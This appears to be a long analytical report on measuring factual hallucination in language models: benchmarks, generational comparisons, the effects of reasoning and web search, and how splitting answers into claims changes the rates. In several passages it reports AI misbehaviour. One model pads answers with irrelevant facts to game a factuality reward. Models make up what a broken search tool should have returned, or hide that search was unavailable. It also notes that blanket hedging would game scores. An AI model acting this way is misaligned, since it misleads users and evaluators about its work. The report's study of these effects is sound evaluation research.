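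These numbers don't measure how often the reports are factually wrong, because a source can support a claim and still be mistaken. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (August 2026) found no benchmark that traces a claim from its citation to the cited passage and then checks whether the source is reliable. Older pipelines such as SAFE don't solve this problem. On a set of claims from research reports, SAFE was 27.5 percentage points less accurate than the checker built for *DeepFact* (2026).

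### Changes between model generations

Scoring old and new models with the same pipeline avoids most of the problems of comparing system cards. HalluHard does this for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which were released four months apart. All the figures here were measured with browsing off and count claims that have a faulty reference or lack full support.

| Field | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
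| Law | 46.9% | 33.5% |
| Research | 87.3% | 75.3% |
| Medicine | 83.8% | 74.0% |
| Average | 72.7% | 60.9% |

The average fell by 16%, and the versions without thinking improved by the same proportion, from 78.9% to 66.2%. GPT-5.2's more recent training data probably doesn't explain the improvement, since the research and medical questions come from documents published no later than 2023. The later figures for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 on ChatGPT-style prompts imply a larger drop in false claims, of 27%, but the 16% improvement comes from a test that OpenAI doesn't control.

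*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports a larger change over a longer period, but it measures references instead of claims. Ten models received the same academic prompts. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, invented 45.3% of its references, and GPT-5-mini invented 11.4%. The newer model also gave fewer references in total, 3,555 compared with 7,824. It gave 26% fewer real references and 89% fewer invented ones, so some of the improvement comes from giving fewer references, but most of it is genuine.

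A third measure has changed little since 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated a 2024 test of how often models name software packages that don't exist. The five newer models invented 3.63% to 5.02% of the packages they named, compared with 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in 2024, and an average of 5.2% for commercial models that year. But GPT-4 Turbo was a flagship, while the newer group includes small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

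Rankings from these narrower tests don't carry over to other tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best of the five models at naming real packages but the worst of the ten at naming real references, inventing 56.8% of the references it gave. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest hallucination rate per package mentioned but the lowest per response, because it refused almost a third of the prompts.

HalluHard's published results only cover models up to December 2025, so they can't confirm the improvements that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 through GPT-6 Astra. Those claims most need an outside check because OpenAI's prompts are private.

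### Hard prompts and ordinary use

The main argument for easier prompts is that a set chosen for its difficulty can't be used to estimate how often a model is wrong in everyday use. Chen and colleagues kept the questions that models failed, which partly explains the high error rate on them. Converting the 40% error rate on FACTORY Hard into a rate for typical users would require knowing how many of their questions are that hard.

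Real user prompts seem considerably easier. *FactBench* (2025) selected 1,000 prompts from real user conversations because they frequently led models into factual errors, and sorted them into easy, moderate and hard. Even so, Chen and colleagues found in early trials that leading models had support for over 90% of their claims on the easy and moderate prompts. The share would presumably be higher on a random sample of conversations.

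The right mix of easy and hard questions also depends on the user. For the 2025 models in FACTORY, about 10% of claims were unsupported on LongFact, the easy set, and 40% on the hard set. If all answers were the same length, someone who asks one hard question in twenty would see about 11.5% unsupported claims overall, while a researcher for whom half the questions are hard would see 25%.

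## Do reasoning and web search lower the rate?

Web search usually lowers the hallucination rate, especially on questions about particular people. Reasoning has no consistent effect. Some reasoning models make far more errors in long answers than models that don't reason before answering, and others make fewer, probably depending on how their developers trained them. Comparing a new model with an older one can hide this difference between search and reasoning, because the new model often has both better search and more reasoning.

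### GPT-5 models without search

OpenAI ran its public-prompt test with browsing on and off. The table gives the share of claims that o3 marked false, first with browsing off and then, in brackets, with browsing on. Claims marked unsure apparently don't count as errors.

| Model | Reasoning | LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | FActScore prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | yes | 1.1% (0.7%) | 1.4% (0.8%) | 3.7% (1.0%) |
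| gpt-5-thinking-mini | yes | 0.9% (0.6%) | 1.8% (0.8%) | 3.7% (1.0%) |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | yes | 0.9% (0.9%) | 3.1% (1.9%) | 7.8% (2.1%) |
| o3 | yes | 5.9% (4.5%) | 7.9% (5.1%) | 24.2% (5.7%) |
| o4-mini | yes | 2.3% (3.1%) | 9.6% (4.1%) | 37.7% (5.1%) |
| gpt-5-main | no | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |

This report matches rates to models by the order of the chart's legend, and two checks support the match. First, OpenAI states in the card that gpt-5-thinking makes over five times fewer errors than o3 in both settings, and the browsing-off rates above differ by factors of 5.4, 5.6 and 6.5. Second, OpenAI's post for developers lists rates by model name at high reasoning effort, including 23.5% for o3 and 38.7% for o4-mini on the FActScore prompts. Neither check distinguishes gpt-5-main from GPT-4o, so their rows could be swapped. Both are non-reasoning models,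 and a third, GPT-4.1, had a similar rate of 6.7% in the developer post.

Without search, o3's rate on biographies was roughly four times GPT-4o's, although o3 reasons before it answers and GPT-4o doesn't. This is evidence against the view that reasoning by itself reduces errors. It also affects how to read OpenAI's headline comparison, because o3 was an unusually poor baseline. gpt-5-thinking's rate was only about a third lower than GPT-4o's on biographies, and no lower on LongFact.

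On SimpleQA's short questions, without web access, o3 answered 54% correctly and 46% wrongly, while GPT-4o answered 44% correctly and 52% wrongly. So o3 seems to have learned more facts than GPT-4o, yet it made more false claims in biographies. This is likely because o3 filled its biographies with details it had only partly learned, but that can't be tested without claim counts.

Search made the most difference on biographies. Turning it off multiplied the five reasoning models' rates by about 4 to 7 on the FActScore biography prompts, but had little effect on LongFact-Concepts, where o4-mini did slightly better without it. A model can explain a general idea from memory, whereas a biography of a minor politician needs specific dates and offices.

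These rates also allow a rough separation of the three changes that releases mix. Going from GPT-4o without search to gpt-5-thinking with search, the rate on biographies falls from 5.6% to 1.0%:

- a newer model without reasoning (gpt-5-main): 5.6% to 6.9%
- a reasoning model of the same generation (gpt-5-thinking): 6.9% to 3.7%
- search added: 3.7% to 1.0%

The middle step doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because OpenAI trained gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking as separate models. The order of the steps can also greatly change each one's share of the drop. The rate falls by 23.2 points from o3 without search to gpt-5-thinking with search. Search accounts for 18.5 of those points if it is added first but 2.7 if the model is changed first, and the newer model accounts for the rest.

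### Reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* compares two open reasoning models with similar models that don't reason: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. The prompts came from six sets, including 141 information-seeking queries (FAVA) and 241 instructions from real users (AlpacaFact). VERISCORE checked the claims by searching Google for evidence. The table shows the share of claims without support, which includes claims VERISCORE couldn't settle.

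| Prompts | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Qwen 2.5 32B | QwQ-32B (reasoning) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongFact-Objects | 25.0% | 34.7% | 26.4% | 43.3% |
| FAVA | 37.0% | 49.2% | 42.2% | 55.7% |
| AlpacaFact | 33.1% | 44.5% | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| FActScore biographies | 60.2% | 68.2% | 73.5% | 84.5% |
| FACTORY Hard | 77.7% | 85.2% | 77.4% | 86.1% |
| FactBench Hard | 37.1% | 49.9% | 37.8% | 53.9% |
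| Average | 45.0% | 55.3% | 48.6% | 61.7% |

The reasoning model did worse on every set. But when GPT-4o compared the answers for overall quality, it chose R1's over V3's 55% of the time and QwQ's over Qwen's 68% of the time. A developer who tuned a model on such judgments could make it less accurate without noticing.

R1 did better than V3 on short questions in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It answered 28.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for V3, and 79.0% of the questions in TriviaQA, an easier trivia set, compared with 76.8%. As with o3 and GPT-4o, the reasoning model is better at answering a single hard question but worse at writing a page of facts. Results on short questions are therefore a poor guide to how reasoning affects long answers.

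Yao and colleagues link the effect to how developers turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model. Some developers first train it on written examples of long reasoning (supervised fine-tuning), then reward it for correct answers to problems that a computer can check (reinforcement learning). Others use only one of these stages. The four models trained with both stages, including R1, gained 0.6 to 4.7 points of accuracy on each test. With reinforcement learning alone, five of six scores fell, one by 29.9 points. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the average over the two tests fell for all five models, by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

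Yao and colleagues compared released models rather than training their own, so these results are correlations. The groups also differ in other ways, such as size and training data. The accuracy score counts a missing answer the same as a false one, and some of the weaker models repeated the same thought until they ran out of space. The number of stages can't be the whole explanation, because R1 went through both and still did worse than V3 on long answers.

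Yao and colleagues also report that the one-stage models' internal states became less informative about whether their answers were correct, but the evidence is shaky. They trained a probe to predict correctness from a model's internal state, and nine of the ten probe accuracies they report are identical to the models' own TriviaQA scores, which looks like a copying mistake.

### More reasoning within one model

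Switching reasoning on or off in one model is a cleaner test than comparing two models. With browsing off, reasoning lowered the average share of cited claims that failed on HalluHard's law, research and medical questions. The drop was about 6 percentage points for GPT-5 and 5 for GPT-5.2, roughly half the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the change was only 1 point, too small to mean much.

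Fan and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning on the legal questions. *HalluWorld*, a 2026 benchmark, did the same with questions about a simulated grid world, where the correct answers are known exactly. The two tests measure very different things, so only the changes within each row are informative.

| Test | Model | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
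| HalluHard, law | GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 25.7% |
| HalluHard, law | Claude Opus 4.5 | not tested | 46.2% | 44.7% | 44.8% |
| Grid world | GPT-5.5 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Grid world | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2% | 8.1% | 7.7% | 8.0% |

For GPT-5.2, a little reasoning lowered the rate a lot, but adding more had no consistent effect. The rates in the other three rows barely change. *HalluWorld* (2026) reports one weak spot, questions about cause and effect, where Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 19.7% without reasoning to 27.1% at the maximum setting.

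*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) reports the broadest test of this kind, in which 14 reasoning models answered short questions from memory. Most of the models were told to answer only when sure. Accuracy rarely kept improving with more reasoning, which often increased the share of all questions answered wrongly. On SimpleQA, that share rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, by more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI.

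The change came mostly from how willing the models were to answer. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors on SimpleQA, 95% were on questions it had declined when it reasoned less. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors when it reasoned more, but 93% of the errors it avoided became refusals rather than correct answers. In a long answer, a model can likewise leave out a doubtful detail.

There is less public evidence for models from late 2026. In OpenAI's test on user-flagged conversations, GPT-6 Astra improved most over GPT-5.6 Sol at very low reasoning settings. This suggests that a newer model can get more facts right without more reasoning, although Sol may just have had more room to improve at those settings.

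The reasoning setting also matters when reading a system card, since OpenAI ran its safety tests of the August 2026 models at the lowest settings but its capability tests at the highest.

### How thinking can help or hurt

Thinking can help a model recall facts that it has stored but can't state directly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has encoded from facts it never learned. In models built for reasoning, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the model couldn't state directly, but only about 5% to 20% of those it hadn't encoded. Thinking helped most with rare facts. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones.

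*Thinking to Recall* (2026) gives two reasons for the gain. Generating more text gives the model more computation before it answers, and recalling related facts can lead it to the right answer. But when the model invents facts along the way, its final answers are less often correct.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng argue that thinking longer can't help a model produce a fact it never stored if that fact can't be worked out from anything else, such as an obscure person's birthday, because thinking adds no outside information. Their argument doesn't rule out better recall of stored facts, so it is compatible with the two studies above. But it implies that if more thinking makes a model attempt more questions about facts it never stored, its errors will rise.

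**Self-checking** seems to fix some errors and introduce others. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reports that, in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, thinking corrected a wrong answer on 12.3% of TriviaQA questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 5.4%. The net gain was about 7 percentage points, but nearly a third of these changes were for the worse.

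Zhao, Hooi and Ng describe how a check can turn into confirmation bias. Asked when a researcher received an honour, gpt-oss-20b began with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and ended up fairly confident in 2005, which was wrong. They add that wrong answers first appear earlier in the reasoning at high effort, on average 17% of the way through instead of 46%. But the reasoning was more than eight times longer, so the wrong answer probably appeared later in absolute terms, which makes this evidence weaker than the percentages suggest.

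**Rewards for final answers** are another likely cause. Kalai and colleagues argue that if training gives credit only for correct answers, a model loses nothing by guessing. The amount of guessing can change greatly between models, as OpenAI's smaller ones show. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined almost no questions. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got about as many right (22%) but only 26% wrong, because it declined about half. On biographies without search, its hallucination rate was a tenth of o4-mini's. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* similarly suggests that R1 and QwQ did badly because their training concentrated on mathematics and code.

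The evidence that longer answers raise the error rate is mixed. QwQ fits this explanation, since it gave more supported claims per answer than Qwen (an average of 27.3, compared with 21.9) and also more unsupported ones. R1, however, had a higher error rate than V3 while giving fewer supported claims. Fan and colleagues blame longer, more detailed answers for the lack of steady improvement at higher reasoning effort. GPT-5.2 did cite more sources as effort rose, from 647 without reasoning to 920 at high effort, but its error rate was lowest at high effort.

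*PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that don't exist, gives more reason to doubt that the amount of thinking is the cause. Reasoning models invented more than non-reasoning models, but more effort didn't increase the rate. gpt-oss-20b did better at medium effort than at low, the opposite of its result on SimpleQA, although its reasoning often ran past the length limit at medium and high effort.

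### Training a model to reason about facts

If the rewards are part of the problem, rewarding accuracy in long answers should help. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* tests this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The researchers first trained it on examples of reasoning about factual questions, and then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R

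T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that are supported. R is 1 if a language model judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two. An answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 gets 0.73 for precision. With λ at 0.01 and μ at 0.1, it gets another 0.03 for detail, and another 0.1 if the judge prefers it.

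The reward includes a relevance term because the model learned to score well on the other terms by adding irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, it answered that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The table shows the results of different rewards, averaged over the same six prompt sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

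| Reward | Claims without support | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none (original model) | 55.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| precision | 30.3% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| precision and detail | 25.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| precision and relevance | 31.9% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| all three, λ = 0.01 | 32.9% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
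| all three, λ = 0.1 | 33.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with the lowest hallucination rate wrote the answers that GPT-4o rated lowest, because it padded them with true but general statements. Claim-level rates and F1@K don't measure relevance, so they can't show this padding.

The paper's main result, a 23.1-point drop in the hallucination rate with 23% more supported claims, comes from the version without a separate detail term. The precision term already penalizes very short answers slightly because its denominator is the number of claims plus 1, so one correct claim alone scores 0.5 and 50 correct claims score 0.98.

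The experiment shows that a reasoning model can learn to make fewer unsupported claims while saying more. It doesn't show that the reasoning was necessary, because the table has no non-reasoning model trained with the same reward. The researchers used versions of VERISCORE for both training and testing, though with a different model doing the checking in each, and no humans verified the results. Some of the gain could therefore come from the model learning what VERISCORE accepts.

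### What search doesn't fix

Web search greatly improves accuracy when one page holds the answer. gpt-5-thinking got 55% of SimpleQA questions right without web access, and Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% with web access. Long answers benefit less, because the model has to find many pages and report each one correctly.

Without web search, 28.1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims on HalluHard's research questions had faulty references, and 73.8% weren't fully supported by their source. Search cut faulty references by more than three quarters, but claims without full support fell by less than a third. For Opus 4.5, claims without full support fell by about two thirds, from 83.9%. Search mostly stopped the models from inventing papers, but it didn't ensure that they described papers accurately.

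Web search doesn't help when a fact isn't on any page the model can reach or the page is wrong, and the search tool itself may fail. In a test reported in the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI deliberately broke the browsing tool and counted how often a model misled the user, for example by making up what it should have looked up. o3 did this 61% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 11%. A year later, in a similar test at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention that search was unavailable.

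### When the grader searches the same web

Part of the measured benefit of search may come from the grader. When a model searches, its claims come from pages that a grader with a search engine can easily find. An answer from memory may include a true claim that appears only in a book or deep inside a long document. SAFE checks claims against only snippets of pages, so it can easily miss the evidence and count the claim as an error. OpenAI's grader can mark the claim "unsure" instead, which reduces this problem.

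Under either rule, errors shared by the model and the grader can make search look more helpful than it is. Suppose two models each make 100 claims, 3 of them false. The model with search copies two of its errors from popular web pages and makes the third by misreading a page. The grader finds the same popular pages and catches only the misreading, for a rate of 1%. The model without search makes up all three of its errors, and the grader catches them all, for a rate of 3%. Search appears to have removed two thirds of the errors, although both models were equally accurate.

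Errors copied from the web can't explain most of o3's improvement on biographies, from 24.2% to 5.7%. Nearly a fifth of its claims would have to be such errors, which is implausible for people notable enough to have Wikipedia pages. For gpt-5-thinking, the whole difference is 2.7 points, so even a small number of these errors could account for a noticeable part of it.

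## How much does the splitting of answers into claims change the rate?

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, ran seven extractors on the same biographies and got average FActScores from 24.1% to 35.3%. One extractor accounts for most of that range, and the other six scored within 2.3 points of each other. A 2.3-point difference is minor when about two thirds of claims lack support, as they did here, but it is larger than the entire hallucination rate OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking on public prompts.

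### Claim size

As an invented example, a model might write, "The Chilean botanist Ana Moreno founded the Valdivia Seed Library in 1987 and ran it with her brother Luis," and get only the year wrong.

| Split into three claims | Split into six claims |
| --- | --- |
| Moreno was a Chilean botanist. | Moreno was Chilean. |
| | Moreno was a botanist. |
| Moreno founded the Valdivia Seed Library in 1987. (false) | Moreno founded the Valdivia Seed Library. |
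| | The library dates from 1987. (false) |
| Moreno ran the library with her brother Luis. | Moreno ran the library with Luis. |
| | Luis is Moreno's brother. |
| **1 of 3 false: 33%** | **1 of 6 false: 17%** |

Finer splitting doesn't always lower the rate, because an extractor may repeat the wrong detail. Wanner and colleagues noticed that FActScore's extractor often writes a series of claims that each add something to the one before. It might list both "Moreno founded a library in 1987" and "Moreno founded the Valdivia Seed Library in 1987". If two of the six claims contain the wrong year, the rate is back to 33%.

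A different risk with large claims is that the grader passes them on partial evidence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error with statements that the extractor did not split. If the grader finds a page confirming that Moreno founded the library but overlooks the year, the three-claim version has a rate of 0%.

There is no agreed size for a claim. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of them.

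Some statements also lose part of their meaning when split. *VERISCORE* gives the example that winning a 1968 championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Checking separately that he won the championship and that he had the reputation doesn't check whether the win strengthened it.

### Opinions and hedged statements

Some sentences contain nothing to check, but FActScore and SAFE extract claims from every sentence. From the texts used for *VERISCORE*, SAFE extracted claims such as "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV." No grader can find support for these, so any pipeline that treats unsupported claims as errors will count them.

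*VERISCORE*'s extractor keeps only verifiable claims. It defines these as descriptions of a single event or state, with whatever details of time and place are needed to identify it, and it ignores advice, fiction and opinions. Suppose an answer contains 20 factual claims, two of them false, and five opinions:

- If the extractor skips the opinions, the rate is 2/20, or 10%.
- If it keeps them and unsupported claims count as errors, the rate is 7/25, or 28%.
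- If it keeps them and only false claims count as errors, the rate is 2/25, or 8%.

Three raters compared the claims that *VERISCORE* and SAFE extracted from 120 texts, and preferred *VERISCORE*'s in 93% of their 360 judgments. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the raters were told to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what *VERISCORE* was designed to produce. The researchers also left out SAFE's relevance filter to save time and money.

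The treatment of opinions and advice probably makes little difference to the rate on LongFact, but it could make a large difference on ChatGPT-style prompts. *VERISCORE*'s extractor found 2.24 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's answers to LongFact prompts, but only 0.92 in answers to prompts that ChatGPT users had shared online. It found 2.08 in GPT-4's biographies and 0.03 in short stories.

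The handling of hedges also affects the rate. Given the statement that Moreno "may have" founded the library in 1987, the extractor can drop the hedge, keep it, or skip the statement. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, two of them wrong, and one of the wrong claims is hedged. Dropping the hedge gives a rate of 2/20, or 10%. Skipping the statement, as HalluHard's extractor does with expressions of uncertainty, gives 1/19, or 5.3%. Keeping the hedge probably gives 1/20, or 5%, since it's hard to refute a claim that something may have happened.

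Skipping hedged claims, or keeping the hedge as part of the claim, rewards a model for expressing uncertainty. That seems fair, but a model could then lower its rate by hedging everything, without getting more facts right.

### Repeated and trivial claims

A model can also improve its score by stating the obvious or repeating itself. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could score over 80% while conveying almost no knowledge.

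Extractors can create repetition even when the answer contains none. SAFE's extractor split a statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, the first being that the house is a place and the last that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world.

CORE is a filter that sits between the extractor and the grader. It selects a set of claims in which no claim follows from another, and requires a minimum share of them to match the text they came from. Among the sets that meet these conditions, it picks the one with the highest total weight, where

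weight of a claim = −log P(claim, given trivial facts)

For biographies, the trivial facts might be that the person exists, breathes and is famous. With natural logarithms, a claim that is 99% likely given these facts has a weight of 0.01, and one that is 5% likely has a weight of 3.0. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, biographies padded with repetition or obvious facts could outscore unpadded ones under the usual methods, but not after CORE had filtered the claims.

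Filtering out trivial claims would raise an accurate model's hallucination rate, because nearly all of those claims are true. If 7 of 1,000 claims are false and the filter drops 400 trivial claims, all of them true, the rate rises from 0.7% to 1.2%. OpenAI's extractor leaves out repeated claims but keeps trivial ones.

CORE's two main criteria don't catch padding that is specific and true but irrelevant, such as the facts about immigration law that a model added to a lawyer's biography in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Jiang and colleagues offer an optional relevance check that gives irrelevant claims a weight of zero.

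### Missing context

Many extractors rewrite claims to be self-contained, for example by changing "She founded it in 1987" to "Moreno founded the library in 1987", but rewriting can change what a claim says. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) tells its extractor to copy the answer's wording exactly, so that it doesn't silently correct mistakes. Otherwise, the extractor might replace a wrong year with the right one, and the model's error would not be counted. Exact copying prevents this but leaves pronouns unresolved.

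OpenAI doesn't count o3's extraction mistakes against the model being tested, but this rule doesn't cover errors in the answer that o3 corrects while extracting the claims. Those errors could go uncounted unless the grader detects them in the full answer.

Some sentences are ambiguous even in context. Claimify, an extractor that Dasha Metropolitansky and Jonathan Larson introduced in 2025, extracts claims only from sentences it can interpret with confidence. This avoids counting errors the model didn't make, but it leaves fewer claims to check in a vague answer.

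*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* reports a manual check of 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a recent extractor, drew from longer answers. Only 13 claims made no sense on their own, which suggests that the extractor handles context fairly well. All but one of the 410 matched the answer they came from, but the answers could still be wrong, because a claim can faithfully repeat a false sentence. In the same study, Wikipedia didn't support 21% to 35% of the claims in the biographies, depending on the model.

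One misreported claim in 410 (0.24%) is negligible next to error rates of 21% to 35%, but perhaps not next to the rates of about 1% that OpenAI and SpaceXAI report. With a sample this small, the true share of misreported claims could be as high as about 1.4%. If a grader marked all such claims false, a model that made no errors could have a hallucination rate of 1%.

### True claims in a false biography

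Suppose a botanist and a footballer are both named Ana Moreno, and a biography says that Ana Moreno founded a seed library and played for Chile. A grader that checks each claim separately can find support for both, although neither person did both.

Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee showed in 2024 that language models do mix up people in this way, and that FActScore overestimates the accuracy of the resulting biographies. The models they tested scored much lower on their corrected version, D-FActScore, which takes into account which person each claim is about.

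A grader that searches the whole web for one claim at a time is probably the most prone to this problem. OpenAI's grader is more likely to catch the mix-up because it receives the full answer, but it still judges individual claims.

### Does splitting help the grader?

Splitting an answer into claims should make it easier to check, because short claims are simpler than long passages. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) tested this on texts that people had already labeled. The pipeline judged whether each text was supported, either by checking the whole text directly or by splitting it into claims, checking them and combining the results. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported texts and on unsupported ones. Guessing would score 50%.

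| Texts | Grader | No splitting | *VERISCORE*'s extractor | FActScore's extractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statements from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Statements from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Splitting tended to help weak graders and long texts, and to hurt strong graders and short texts. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let A be the grader's accuracy on a text or claim of a given complexity, e the chance that a single search misleads it, and E the combined chance of errors from splitting and from searching many times. Then:

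accuracy without splitting = A(whole text) × (1 − e)

accuracy with splitting = A(single claims) × (1 − E)

The researchers didn't measure e or E, but invented numbers can show the trade-off. Suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. For a weak grader that is 60% accurate on whole texts and 75% on single claims, splitting raises overall accuracy from 57% to 64%. For a strong grader that is 85% accurate on whole texts and 90% on single claims, splitting lowers it from 81% to 77%.

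Hu and colleagues sorted the splitting errors into four types: leaving out context, writing vague claims, splitting too finely and changing the meaning. VERISCORE's extractor tended to leave things out, while FActScore's split too finely, producing 8.7 claims per ChatGPT answer compared with 5.1. When GPT-4o revised the claims from FActScore's extractor, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. This was slightly better than its accuracy with no splitting, which suggests that the problem was mostly poor splitting.

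The best number of claims also depends on the length of the text. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o split texts of one to nine sentences into a fixed number of claims and scored the verdicts from 0 to 1. For single sentences, the score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell to 0.62 with nine.

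Other studies support the idea that splitting answers more finely isn't always better. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting each statement into two to four claims barely changed GPT-4's accuracy as a grader. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that some graders, including a small Llama model, are more accurate at claim sizes other than the one FActScore's instructions produce. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting improved accuracy only when each claim came with its own matching evidence, and it could reduce accuracy when the grader got the same evidence for every claim. OpenAI's pipeline at least allows separate searches for each claim.

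A claim-level rate requires some splitting, so a developer can't avoid all the errors it introduces. But with a strong grader such as o3, splitting answers into very small claims probably adds more errors than it prevents.

### The same answers with different extractors

Wanner and colleagues used biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 models from 2023 or earlier. They kept the texts and the grader the same and changed only the extractor. The match column shows the share of extracted claims that the original sentence supported, according to the grader.

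| Extractor | Claims per biography | Claims matching the sentence | Average FActScore | GPT-4's FActScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore's instructions | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% | 55.9% |
| FActScore's instructions, one worked example | 33.9 | 96.5% | 35.3% | 54.9% |
| Instructions to split "as much as possible" | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% | 56.1% |
| Instructions plus a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% | 53.3% |
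| Coarse splitting (WiCE) | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% | 54.8% |
| Wanner and colleagues' fine splitting | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% | 51.1% |
| Grammar-based splitting (PredPatt) | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |

PredPatt, which splits sentences by their grammar, produced claims such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. Removing claims that didn't match their source sentence raised PredPatt's average score only to 27.6%, while the score with FActScore's instructions rose to 38.0%. Mismatched claims therefore explain little of the gap. Wanner and colleagues suspect that many of PredPatt's claims would never appear explicitly on Wikipedia, whether or not they are true.

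The finest extractor produced more than twice as many claims as the coarsest, but their average scores were the same. The effect varied by model. Compared with coarse splitting, fine splitting lowered GPT-4's score by 3.7 points but raised the score of Dolly, a much weaker model, from 13.9% to 16.5%. Part of Dolly's gain may come from avoiding FActScore's penalty for answers with ten claims or fewer, which Wanner and colleagues appear to have kept. Coarse splitting produced only about 15 claims from an average Dolly biography, so many of its answers could have been penalized.

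A comparison of claims with whole sentences shows a much larger effect. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* graded the same biographies both ways against Wikipedia:

| Model | Claims graded incorrect | Sentences graded incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 20.8% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.7% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.7% | 53.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.4% | 58.9% |
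| GPT-4o mini | 35.3% | 65.3% |

The rate roughly doubles when it is counted by sentence instead of by claim, because a sentence contains about five claims on average and one hallucinated claim can make the whole sentence count as hallucinated. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers removed subjective claims but kept every sentence.

Model rankings stayed mostly the same in both studies. GPT-4 came first and ChatGPT second with six of Wanner and colleagues' seven extractors, but GPT-4 fell to third with PredPatt. Most of the other changes were swaps between models with similar scores. In the comparison of claims and sentences, only the two Gemini models changed places, and they were about a point apart.

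Those models' rates differed by many points, which makes their ranking hard to change. The best models of 2026 are much closer. In SpaceXAI's test, for example, Grok 4.5 had a rate of 0.98% and GPT-5.5 a rate of 1.14%. With PredPatt excluded, the choice of extractor changed GPT-4's share of unsupported claims from 43.9% to 48.9%, an increase of about a tenth. The same proportional change would move a rate of 1% by about 0.1 points, which is more than half the gap between Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5.

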